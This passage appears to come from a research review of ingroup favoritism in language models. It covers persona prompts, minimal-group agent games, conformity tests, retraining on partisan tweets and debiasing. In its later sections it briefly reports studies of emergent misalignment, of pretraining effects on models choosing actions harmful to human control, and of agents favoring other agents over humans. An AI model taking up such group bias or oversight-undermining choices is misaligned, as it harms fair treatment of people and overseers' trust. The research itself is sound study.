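Copying signals between the two models in a matched pair would be a stronger test. Researchers could record the signals that distinguish "we" from "they" in the Llama 3 base model and insert them into Meta's tuned version. If this produced many more hostile sentences than inserting equally strong signals elsewhere, and the model still wrote normal English, the tuned model would still have the mechanism that turns those signals into hostility. If the insertion had no effect, it would be more plausible that tuning had removed the mechanism. But tuning might also have changed how the network encodes "we" and "they", so that the inserted signals no longer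 meant the same thing.

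## Personas and observed group behavior as triggers of favoritism

A model that shows little favoritism by default may show much more once a prompt assigns it to a group. Researchers have done this by telling the model who it is, for example a conservative or a member of the blue team, or by showing it a record of how its group has behaved.

### Political personas

Prama and colleagues repeated the "We are" and "They are" test after telling five tuned models to consider themselves liberals or conservatives in American politics. GPT-4.1 again rated each sentence from 0 to 100. These are the hostility scores for four of the models:

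| Model | Default | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok-3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

In a separate run, the fifth model, Gemma 2, scored 56.7 by default, 67.5 as a liberal and 85.7 as a conservative. Personas also raised Llama's solidarity score, from 53.1 to 92.2 with a liberal persona and 76.3 with a conservative one.

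The persona prompts changed the topic as well as the speaker. By default, the models wrote about people decorating a room with seashells or planning a surprise party. With a persona, they wrote about taxes, borders and civil rights, where sentences about "they" are more likely to be critical regardless of who writes them. Asking the models to write about American politics without assigning them a side would show how much of the increase in measured favoritism comes from the topic.

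The rating scale also can't distinguish ordinary political disagreement from dehumanizing language. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give higher scores to sentences that sort people into groups, identify with one of them and compare it with others. A conservative sentence about commitment to protecting the Constitution scored 100, and so did one that accused opponents of ruining the country with reckless spending. In a separate list of examples, "They are subhuman and unworthy of respect" scored 95. A score of 87 might therefore reflect only ordinary political disagreement.

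The liberal persona may have scored lower on hostility partly because "they" did not always mean its opponents. The sentences closest to its typical use of "they" include praise for advocates of social justice, presumably fellow liberals. When the researchers told the models to write about the opposing party, average hostility rose by 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones. The conservative personas were still 10.5% more hostile, so the meaning of "they" explains little of the difference.

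In the same study, the hostility score of GPT-2, a base model, rose only from 65.7 to 72.3 with the liberal persona and 70.1 with the conservative one, while its solidarity score rose from 68.7 to about 83 with both. A persona can therefore have some effect without post-training. GPT-2 is bad at following instructions, though, and the persona may have affected its scores just by putting a political word near the start of the text. The larger increases in tuned models could mean that those models follow the persona instruction better, rather than that they are more hostile.

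Earlier chat models also reacted to personas. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and a Llama 2 chat model to rate their agreement with statements about individualism and collectivism from 1 to 9, in six languages, with and without a persona. An individualist persona made the models agree a little more with individualist statements and much less with collectivist ones, and collectivist personas had the opposite effect. On average, agreement with the other side's values fell three times as much as agreement with the persona's own values rose.

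This looks like stronger hostility than solidarity, but the scale could produce the same pattern, because a model that already agrees with a statement has little room to agree more. The personas also described the person as attaching "extremely more importance" to one set of values, which comes close to instructing the model to reject the other set. A model can also disagree with collectivism without disliking collectivists.

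### Portrayal or disposition

A model that writes hostile sentences as a conservative may just be portraying conservatives accurately, like a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue. This is a strong objection to the persona scores, because the prompts asked the models only for a sentence in that role.

Researchers could check the accuracy of the portrayal by giving the same prompt to real liberals and conservatives and rating their sentences the same way, which Prama and colleagues did not do. If the model's conservatives turned out to be much more hostile than real ones, the portrayal would be a caricature. That would be a fault, but it wouldn't show that the model itself favors a side.

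A test of disposition needs a task that someone can do in character without favoring anybody. Researchers could give the model a partisan persona and have it grade essays by a fixed rubric, with each writer's party visible. Many real partisans grade fairly, so lower marks for the other party's essays would go beyond what the role requires. The same model should also grade the essays without a persona, after a conversation in which it played one. If the bias continued after the role ended, role-playing would be a poor explanation for it.

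Researchers could also assign the model to an invented group with no known opinions. The model would then have no partisans to imitate, so any favoritism would have to come from a more general tendency to favor its own group or from descriptions of similar experiments in its training data.

### Accepting answers from similar people

Questions with a correct answer come closer to such a test. In the experiments by Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, an *agent*, meaning a copy of a model that acts as one participant, received a persona and answered a multiple-choice question. It then saw the answers of two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again. Where the agent had been right on its own, the researchers calculated

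tribe coefficient = (rate of adopting the similar agent's wrong answer) − (rate of adopting the dissimilar agent's wrong answer).

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the coefficient grew as the two personas became less alike. When both answers were wrong, it rose from 4 to 21 percentage points in GPT-4o, from 1 to 20 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 in Qwen3-8B. The table shows the final accuracy when one persona was nearly identical to the agent's and the other was completely unrelated.

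| Model | Both others wrong | Only the dissimilar one right | Only the similar one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly benefited from a correct answer when it came from someone unlike them. GPT-4o's favoritism was also stronger on subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and tribe coefficient. A model that can't answer a question by itself has to rely on other information, and the persona was nearly all that these prompts revealed about the source.

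Some of that reliance might be sensible. In the example prompt, the agent is a software engineer who values logic, the similar agent is a data scientist, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On a physics question, it is reasonable to guess that the data scientist knows more than the artist. Looking only at agents with an artist's persona would help test this explanation. If they also preferred the artist's answer to the data scientist's on technical questions, expertise could not be the reason.

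Hiding the personas of the other agents brought the coefficient close to zero, so the personas caused the effect rather than the content of the answers. Lei and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-4o, and the simplest worked best. It was an instruction to stay in character but judge facts objectively, whoever stated them. This result fits playing a role better than a fixed disposition, because the model could stop favoring similar people when the role no longer seemed to call for it. An application that assigns personas without such an instruction would still get the less accurate answers.

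### Group labels with and without a cost

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports the most extensive test with arbitrary groups. It tests 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, using adapted versions of the experiments that Tajfel and his colleagues ran on people.

Chen split eight agents into two teams with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own team and a member of the other. Each agent's log recorded the points it gave and received and everyone's team. Afterward, the agents made a series of separate one-time decisions, some with the log and some without it, and some with the team labels visible and some with the labels hidden. The measure was

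favoritism = (points to own team's member) − (points to other team's member).

An agent that gives 8 points to its own side and 2 to the other therefore scores 6. The *label effect* is favoritism with visible labels minus favoritism with hidden labels, both measured without the log. The *history effect* is the further increase in favoritism when the agent also has the log.

The decision had two versions. In the free version, the agent had to give away all ten points and got nothing itself, as in Tajfel's experiments. In the costly version, it could also keep points.

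The label alone had a large effect on most models in the free version. Among the twelve models that clearly responded to it, the median effect was about 6 points, compared with about 2 for the same models in the costly version. Chen concludes that the strong label effects in earlier studies of language models come largely from decisions in which the model gives up nothing. Results from small changes to the prompt support this. Removing the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing lowered the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side from more than half to 25%. Letting the agent keep points lowered it to zero.

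Part of the drop, however, occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points in the costly version, so their favoritism score could be at most 6.6. An agent that keeps six points, gives three to its own side and gives one to the other scores only 2, even though its own side received 75% of what it gave. If it gave away all ten points in the same proportion, it would score 5.

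In one of Chen's prompt variants, the agent kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6 points, or 43% of what it gave away. That variant apparently used GPT-4.1-mini, for which the figure was 62% in the ordinary version, where giving takes nothing from the agent. Making the agent give from its own points weakens the label effect, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

The history effect has the opposite problem. With a log, most models kept no more than 2.8 points, which left more points in which favoritism could appear. Some of the increase in measured favoritism after ten rounds could therefore come from greater generosity.

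### Copying what the group does

Chen's next experiment is more convincing because generosity can't reverse the direction of a preference. Chen replaced the real logs with three invented versions, in which each team had favored itself, everyone had split the points evenly, or the agent's own team had favored the other side. The agents then made costly decisions with the labels hidden, though they could still look up each recipient's team in the log.

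| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | Favoritism after seeing teams favor themselves | Favoritism after seeing own team favor the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
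| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

After seeing even splits, no model's favoritism exceeded 1.6. After seeing its own team favor the other team, every model also favored the other team. An agent that was only repeating the textbook result about minimal groups would have favored its own team regardless of the behavior in the log. Chen infers that the agents conform to the behavior they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their group.

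The average of the last two columns supports this. If an agent had a constant preference for its own side in addition to copying, both columns would rise by the same amount and their average would be above zero. The average is about 0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and −0.1 for Sonnet, but 0.5 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.9 for Haiku, which suggests a small constant preference in those two. A constant preference in Terra might not show up, because its scores are so close to the maximum of 10.

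The phrase "no disposition" in one of Chen's headings still seems too strong. In the costly version, a visible label produced about 2 points of favoritism in most models, even with no log to copy. In another invented history, teams favored their own members, but one teammate had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 favored the generous outsider by 1.3 and 1.6 points when labels were hidden, but favored the stingy teammate by 1.4 and 0.5 points when labels were visible. So the label had some influence of its own, at least in these mid-sized models. The strongest models mostly sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest with the stingy teammate.

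A default test can give misleading results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the live games, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, but every other agent was a copy of Astra, so it had seen only even splits. When the log showed other agents favoring their own side, Astra strongly favored its own too. An evaluator who ran only the live games could easily have concluded that post-training had removed its favoritism. Astra's favoritism was 0.2 when Chen showed it only its own invented past decisions and 5.0 when it saw only the other agents' decisions.

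A changed context can bring ingroup favoritism back, but it can just as easily produce favoritism toward the other team. The return of ingroup favoritism therefore shows that Astra and Sonnet copy the agents around them, and it is poor evidence that an old bias had survived in either model.

Claude Opus 5.5 copied its team when the team favored the other side (−3.2) and repaid a generous outsider (−4.0), but it barely copied favoritism toward its own side (0.8). Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance. Post-training is a plausible source, because developers train models to treat people fairly and might reward generosity to outsiders more than loyalty to a team. Chen tested only eight societies of Opus agents per condition and did not include Anthropic's most capable model, so it is unclear how common this pattern is.

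Other checks help explain what the agents were responding to:

- **Strangers.** After ten rounds, most models also favored newcomers who carried their team's label, although they had never dealt with them.
- **New names.** When Chen hid the labels and gave the recipients new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Earlier favoritism under hidden labels came from recognizing individuals.
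- **Number of rounds.** The history effect grew with the length of the log. GPT-5.6 Terra needed only two rounds to reach its maximum, while GPT-4.1 was still changing after ten.
- **Wording.** Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1-mini, from 3.8 to −0.1. In nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 with every wording.

### Threats and betrayal

Chen also tested the kind of threat that Brewer thought would make loyalty and hostility increase together. The other team excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's team for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favoritism across the models. GPT-4o's favoritism rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0. Several models were already giving everything to their own side, so a threat could hardly have increased their favoritism.

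Betrayal by the agent's own team had a much more consistent effect. Two teammates targeted the agent for five rounds while the rest went along. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave far less even to teammates who were not involved. Most models kept eight or nine of the ten points for themselves, and the agent did not switch its support to the other team.

GPT-5.6 Terra regained more of its favoritism toward its own side when the rest of the team publicly reprimanded the two offenders than when the offenders apologized or returned the points. Fifteen neutral rounds after the intervention, the model favored its own side by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the points were returned, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if there had been no intervention. Conformity would predict this order, since only the reprimand shows that the group as a whole rejects what the offenders did.

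A single teammate's bad behavior mattered less. When a teammate cheated in a tournament, almost every model gave that teammate nothing but treated the rest of the team about the same as before. When a winner shared the prize with the team, agents changed how they treated the winner but not other teammates, although Chen had expected the generosity to spread to the whole group. Establishing a norm seems to take repeated behavior.

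### Refusals in a minimal-group test

Some models sometimes refuse to divide points between groups. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a minimal-group task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one version, the groups were based on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky and the prompt named the experiment. The model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with a warm and cooperative persona, and 1.9% with a skeptical and independent one.

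Comparing favoritism with and without a persona therefore means comparing two sets of answers that refusals have filtered differently. In this version, when the model did answer, its own group's advantage was between 21% and 25% of the points, both without a persona and with the cooperative one. But nobody knows how it would have split the points in the cases it refused. Its average without a persona would be a little under 20% if it had split those points evenly, and about 40% if it had given them all to its own group. A persona could then appear to increase or reduce favoritism just by changing which prompts the model answered.

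The refusals were also easy to miss. Bose's software first recorded them as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model typed curly ones. Similarly, in the study by Arnold and colleagues, an audit that left out refusals would find only an advantage for people described as Black, because the models trusted their reports slightly more when they were willing to judge them.

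Naming the experiment in the prompt can also create an effect. In a famous conformity test, the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt presented an ordinary group task, but it did in 83.3% of cases when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never followed the majority with either prompt. Bose ran the minimal-group task on only one model, so the refusal rates from that task are weak evidence about other chatbots.

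### Humans and other models as the outgroup

Agents increasingly work alongside people and other companies' models, and a prompt can lead them to treat either as an outgroup. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them choose from tables of payoffs like Tajfel's. The agents favored their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but not when the researchers described it as human. The favoritism could return if the agents were unsure whether the others really were human.

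Wang and colleagues think that agents learn a general group bias from human text and, separately, a norm of treating humans well. If so, the norm would be a good example of suppression, because it holds back the bias only when the model recognizes a human. Post-training seems a likely source of the norm, but the experiment doesn't show where the bias or the norm comes from. The agents also gave up nothing by choosing as they did, and in the version of Chen's experiment where this was true, the choices exaggerated the label effect.

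Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured trust instead of generosity. They gave 12 tuned models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. When the prompt didn't mention groups, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how this rate changed when the prompt divided the participants into groups.

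| Groups in the prompt | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green teams | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed their own group slightly more than an unlabeled majority, although the increase for model families was not statistically significant. They distrusted the other group much more consistently, except when it was human. In a similar 1990 experiment with people, participants followed a wrong majority 32% of the time when no groups were involved, 58% when it was their own group and 8% when it was another group. The models showed the same pattern, but their own group influenced them much less than it did the people.

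Distrust looks helpful here only because the majority was always wrong. A model that ignores the green team because of its color would also ignore the team's correct answers, as GPT-4o nearly ignored those from dissimilar personas.

Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the exception for humans. Post-training may teach models to defer to people, which would offset the usual distrust of outsiders. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabeled participants were human, so adding the label changed nothing. The second explanation would be easy to test by asking the models who they think the unlabeled participants are.

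In a classic experiment, people were much less likely to follow the majority when one other participant gave the right answer. A lone dissenter did not have this effect on these models. When the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from the other, the models followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. They then followed an unlabeled majority in 6.7% of cases, their own group in 8.1% and the other group in 5.6%. This resembles the effect of reasoning on Claude's word associations.

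A prompt can shape which group a model treats as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models, truly or falsely, that they were ChatGPT or Gemini, and the models favored the identity they were given. An added instruction to be neutral made little difference, as average scores under the two identities still differed by at least 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. Lei and colleagues had more success with a longer instruction that told the agent exactly what to ignore. The wording may matter, or preferences about brands may be harder to override than judgments about facts. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies similar labels in cooperative games, including false ones that help separate the effect of a model's name from that of its writing style.

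### The missing comparison with base models

Neither Chen nor Soffer and colleagues tested base models, so their experiments can't show whether post-training created, strengthened or weakened the tendency to copy a group.

Either result is plausible. A base model continues patterns, and a log in which each team keeps favoring itself is an easy pattern to continue. But Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues in multiple-choice questions changed the answers of most tuned models far more often than those of their base models. If observed group behavior affects models as those cues do, post-training would have increased the copying. Researchers could fairly easily adapt Chen's log to test a base model by ending it with an unfinished line about the next division of points and comparing the probabilities of the possible numbers.

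*Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B in a related game, the trust game. In this game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner, who may or may not send some back. The models predicted the investor's decision when the players' names suggested their gender and race. With White male investors, tuning raised Llama's average prediction from between $4 and $5 to between $7 and $8, and lowered Mistral's from between $4 and $5 to between $1 and $2. The partner's apparent gender and race affected the predictions of all four models.

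Tuning raised overall trust in some cases and lowered it in others, but it did not eliminate the differences between groups. The models were predicting what a person with a certain name would do, however, so the remaining differences could still be a portrayal of human prejudice.

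## Retraining: how favoritism returns and how it can be lowered

A persona or a log of past choices changes a model's answers but not its parameters. Further training changes the parameters, and anyone can retrain a model if its developer has released them. Retraining can make favoritism much stronger or much weaker. When favoritism appears after retraining, it is harder to tell whether the old tendency has returned or the model has just learned a new one.

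### Training on partisan tweets

Besides running the "We are" and "They are" test on finished models, Hu and colleagues retrained twelve models (four sizes each of GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on political tweets. The tweets came from *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), which sorted American Twitter users by the politicians they followed. It counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. These rules select committed partisans, whose tweets are probably more hostile than the average user's.

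The collection has about 4.76 million tweets for each party, from January 2019 to April 2020. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the Republican tweets and another on the Democratic tweets, going through the tweets once. They used next-token prediction, as in base training, without instructions or ratings.

Both scores rose in every model. On average, the solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50, where 1 means equal odds.

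The higher solidarity ratio doesn't mean that the models became warmer about "we". A regression in the preprint by Hu and colleagues implies that retraining multiplied the odds by these factors:

| Sentence opening | Odds of a positive sentence | Odds of a negative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "We are" | × 1.0 | × 2.1 |
| "They are" | × 0.4 | × 7.2 |

Solidarity rose because the models wrote far fewer positive sentences about "they". The models also wrote more negative sentences about both "we" and "they", but the increase was much larger for "they". If 15% of a model's "they" sentences were negative at the start, multiplying the odds by 7.2 would raise the share to about 56%. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

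BLOOMZ had already been instruction-tuned before this retraining, although Hu and colleagues call all the retrained models base models. None of its four sizes had shown significant hostility before retraining. Afterward, all four showed the same effect as the base models, and Hu and colleagues describe the effect as very similar across models. Instruction tuning therefore gave BLOOMZ no obvious lasting protection.

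However, each model was retrained on more than 350 times as many tweets as OpenAI had prompts for the instruction tuning of its 2022 model. With so much new text, almost any models might end up behaving alike. The regressions also suggest this, because the models' differences in overall negativity almost disappeared after retraining.

### Filtering the tweets

Hu and colleagues then used the smallest GPT-2 to find out which sentences were responsible. They trained it on the full data and on six reduced versions, which kept either half or none of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. They filtered the tweets by tone using VADER, a dictionary-based program, and scored the retrained models' sentences with a different tool, RoBERTa.

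Removing half of the sentences lowered the scores only slightly, and removing all the sentences of one kind lowered them further. Removing all of both kinds brought the scores down to about the level of the original GPT-2 (a solidarity ratio of 2.53 and a hostility ratio of 2.34) or below, with solidarity close to 1.

These runs also serve as a control for the main experiment. The filtered data still consisted of partisan tweets, so political topics and Twitter style alone can't explain the large increases. Half of the warm "we" and hostile "they" sentences were enough to produce most of the effect, which suggests that a developer would have to filter thoroughly.

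But the filter left in negative sentences about "we" and positive ones about "they", so the remaining tweets leaned against the usual bias. GPT-2 may have lost some of its original solidarity because it was trained on tweets that leaned the other way. A better control would keep the same mix of positive and negative sentences for both pronouns. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that data filtered this way may no longer represent people's real views.

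### Recovery or new learning

Much of the increase must have been new learning. Scores also rose for GPT-2 and BLOOM, which had no post-training that could have suppressed them. BLOOM's original hostility ratios were between 1.58 and 2.76, so a return to the base model's behavior would have raised BLOOMZ only to about 2, far below the average of 6.50 after retraining. Some of BLOOMZ's increase, especially at the beginning, could still have been a return to that behavior.

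Jiang and colleagues showed that tweets alone can teach a model many partisan attitudes. They trained one GPT-2 model per party from scratch on the tweets and retrained ordinary GPT-2 models on the same data. They then used the tone of the models' sentences to predict which party's supporters liked each of 30 people and groups better, including feminists, labor unions and big business. Predictions from the models trained from scratch were right up to 90.7% of the time and those from the retrained models up to 97.3%, compared with 70% for always guessing the Democrats.

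Some of this was copying. These researchers made ten passes through the tweets during training, and about two-thirds of the sentences they checked from the retrained models already appeared in the training data. Hu and colleagues made only one pass, which should have reduced copying.

To separate recovery from new learning, researchers could retrain three models of the same size and design on identical examples:

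1. the tuned model;
2. the base model it came from;
3. a "clean" model, which had the same post-training but whose base training left out hostile text about groups.

They would test each model repeatedly during retraining and record how many examples it needed to reach a certain hostility ratio, such as 4. The target has to be above the base model's starting score, or the base model would need no examples at all. The numbers in this table are invented:

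| Tuned | Base | Clean | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 10,000 | Post-training suppressed the tendency, and most of it survived |
| 10,000 | 800 | 10,000 | Post-training removed whatever made hostility easy to learn |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 | Hostility is easy to learn from scratch, so the test can't decide |
| 30,000 | 800 | 10,000 | Post-training made the tuned model resistant |

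The last row needs an explanation because the clean model had the same post-training. A model might build resistance by practicing how to turn hostile completions into harmless ones, and a clean model would rarely produce hostile completions to practice on.

The clean model's base training should still include ordinary insults and angry text, so that it learns the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues' method of selecting sentences by pronoun and tone would be a reasonable start. The researchers would also need several runs per model, because the hostility ratio from a single run is only a rough estimate.

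Hu and colleagues already had two of the three models, BLOOM and BLOOMZ. Testing them after the first few thousand tweets, as well as at the end, could have shown whether BLOOMZ quickly caught up with BLOOM. The clean model would have to be trained from scratch, which takes much less compute with a model as small as GPT-2.

### Reversion toward base behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that tuned models have a general tendency to slip back. They call it elasticity and compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

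(size of base data) × (change in fit to base data) ≈ (size of tuning data) × (change in fit to tuning data)

If the base data is 1,000 times larger than the tuning data, the model's fit to the tuning data changes about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the base data. But the derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the data together. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage can have more influence than its size would suggest, so the formula is more useful for intuition than for prediction.

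The experiments by Ji and colleagues are more persuasive. They tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first. When the negative training began, their scores fell faster, then declined more slowly, and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training.

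It is unsurprising that a model that starts higher falls faster. Its ending up lower is harder to explain without some kind of reversion, but thousands of favorable reviews may teach a model to treat tone as what matters most, and a few unfavorable ones could then flip that habit. The model would be reversing something it learned in tuning rather than returning to its base behavior.

Ji and colleagues also saved copies of models during instruction tuning and trained each copy on answers from an earlier or a later one. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers than when the earlier copy was trained on the later one's. The differences ranged from large to almost zero (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the loss also depends on how predictable each set of answers is.

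The film-review test resembles the "We are" and "They are" test because both measure the tone of completed sentences. If elasticity applies to favoritism, BLOOMZ's hostility should have risen quickly during retraining until it reached about BLOOM's level, and more slowly after that. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory by linking reversion to the examples that differ most from the tuned model's predictions. Hostile tweets would be such examples for a model that mostly writes neutral sentences.

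The initial fall was faster in larger models, within a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more base training. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, current chatbots could revert more easily than the models in these experiments. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether it does, and they didn't include a model that had never learned from unfavorable reviews or unsafe answers.

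### Models that lacked the text from the start

Two groups have trained such models for other purposes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The models trained without this text performed just as well on unrelated tasks. They still resisted gaining the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text. Models with safeguards added after base training withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

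This is the result we would expect from suppression. The safeguards seem to have left most of the knowledge in place, while the filtered models had to learn it from scratch. But expertise in biology requires many facts, while hostility toward "they" may require very few. A model that has learned what an insult is and what "they" means could probably learn to combine them from a few examples, so a filtered model might have much less of an advantage with favoritism.

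The filtered models could still use the dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. Similarly, a model with no hostile text in its base training might copy favoritism from a log like the ones Chen showed to agents.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied something closer to an attitude. They trained four models of the same size on different amounts of text about AI systems and asked each to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of them harmful to human control or trust. The base models' choices differed a lot:

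| Text about AI in base training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Normal amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the first and third models may have been partly guessing, but the fourth clearly wasn't. Some of the differences remained after all four models had identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on additional good stories made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. By analogy, two chatbots with the same post-training could differ in favoritism because of what their base models learned.

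After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad behavior did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct later. If the same is true of favoritism, removing every hostile sentence from the pretraining data might not produce the fairest chatbot.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training a chat model on computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the examples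 mattered more than the code.

The 2026 paper also has some of the best evidence that retraining can bring out something already present in a model. It identifies a set of internal signals, which it associates with a persona, in a model that had not yet had the narrow training. Blocking these signals during the training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without the narrow training raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. If hostility toward outsiders belongs to the same persona, it could return after training on text that doesn't mention groups, though this would have to be measured directly.

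*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured an attitude related to groups. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on examples that were appropriate in their original context, then tested the models in a different one. The rate of unacceptable answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The researchers attribute this to the models applying a lesson where it doesn't belong, which would be new learning rather than the return of an old prejudice. But they didn't run the same training on base models for comparison, so some old prejudice may also have returned. Either way, a developer can't rule out this kind of damage by checking that each training example is harmless.

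Larger models sometimes change less when retrained. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested how narrow training on harmful advice affected a preference for harmless tasks. The preference vanished or reversed in Llama 3.1 8B, became much weaker in Qwen 2.5 14B and weakened only modestly in Qwen 2.5 32B. Ji and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they trained models directly on the behavior they measured. In the 2026 study, the preference was absent from the training data.

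### Deliberate debiasing

Retraining can also reduce favoritism. Prama and colleagues designed ION (Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization), the debiasing procedure mentioned earlier, to do this. They collected 3,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" that GPT-4.1 had rated as biased. A third came from models without a persona, a third from conservative personas and a third from liberal ones. GPT-4.1 gave a judgment on each sentence, and a language model then wrote a neutral version. For example, a sentence that called "they" an enemy to be defeated at all costs became one about opposing views and ongoing debate.

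Instruction tuning then trained the models to respond to the original sentences with the neutral text, and DPO trained them to prefer that text to the biased judgments. The table gives GPT-4.1's solidarity and hostility scores (0 to 100), in that order, without a persona.

| Treatment | Llama 7B | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 75.4 | 68.7 / 65.7 | 64.5 / 56.7 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 49.9 / 59.9 | 65.3 / 62.5 | 62.5 / 47.7 |
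| Instruction tuning only | 37.2 / 28.5 | 28.5 / 33.5 | 27.8 / 28.7 |
| DPO only | 29.5 / 23.2 | 25.7 / 28.7 | 31.5 / 30.3 |
| Both (ION) | 22.6 / 18.4 | 21.4 / 24.7 | 20.0 / 27.3 |

Examples in the prompt lowered favoritism a little, and training lowered it far more. Either kind of training produced most of the reduction by itself. Unlike the instruction tuning in BLOOMZ, this training lowered solidarity as well as hostility, probably because it targeted both directly.

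The main weakness is that GPT-4.1 selected the sentences, supplied the judgments and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. Prama and colleagues had compared its ratings with human ratings, but on sentences from models that hadn't been trained with ION. GPT-4.1 also rated advocacy as bias. It gave a sentence about defending the legal rights of LGBTQ+ people a bias score of 85, and the neutral version only replaced "defenders" with milder wording about support.

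A more independent check uses a list of words rated for happiness. The difference in average happiness between words in "we" and "they" sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.05 on a nine-point scale. However, 0.47 also appears in the researchers' analysis of five newer models, most of which they never treated with ION. If the baseline came from that analysis, the comparison isn't between the same models before and after ION.

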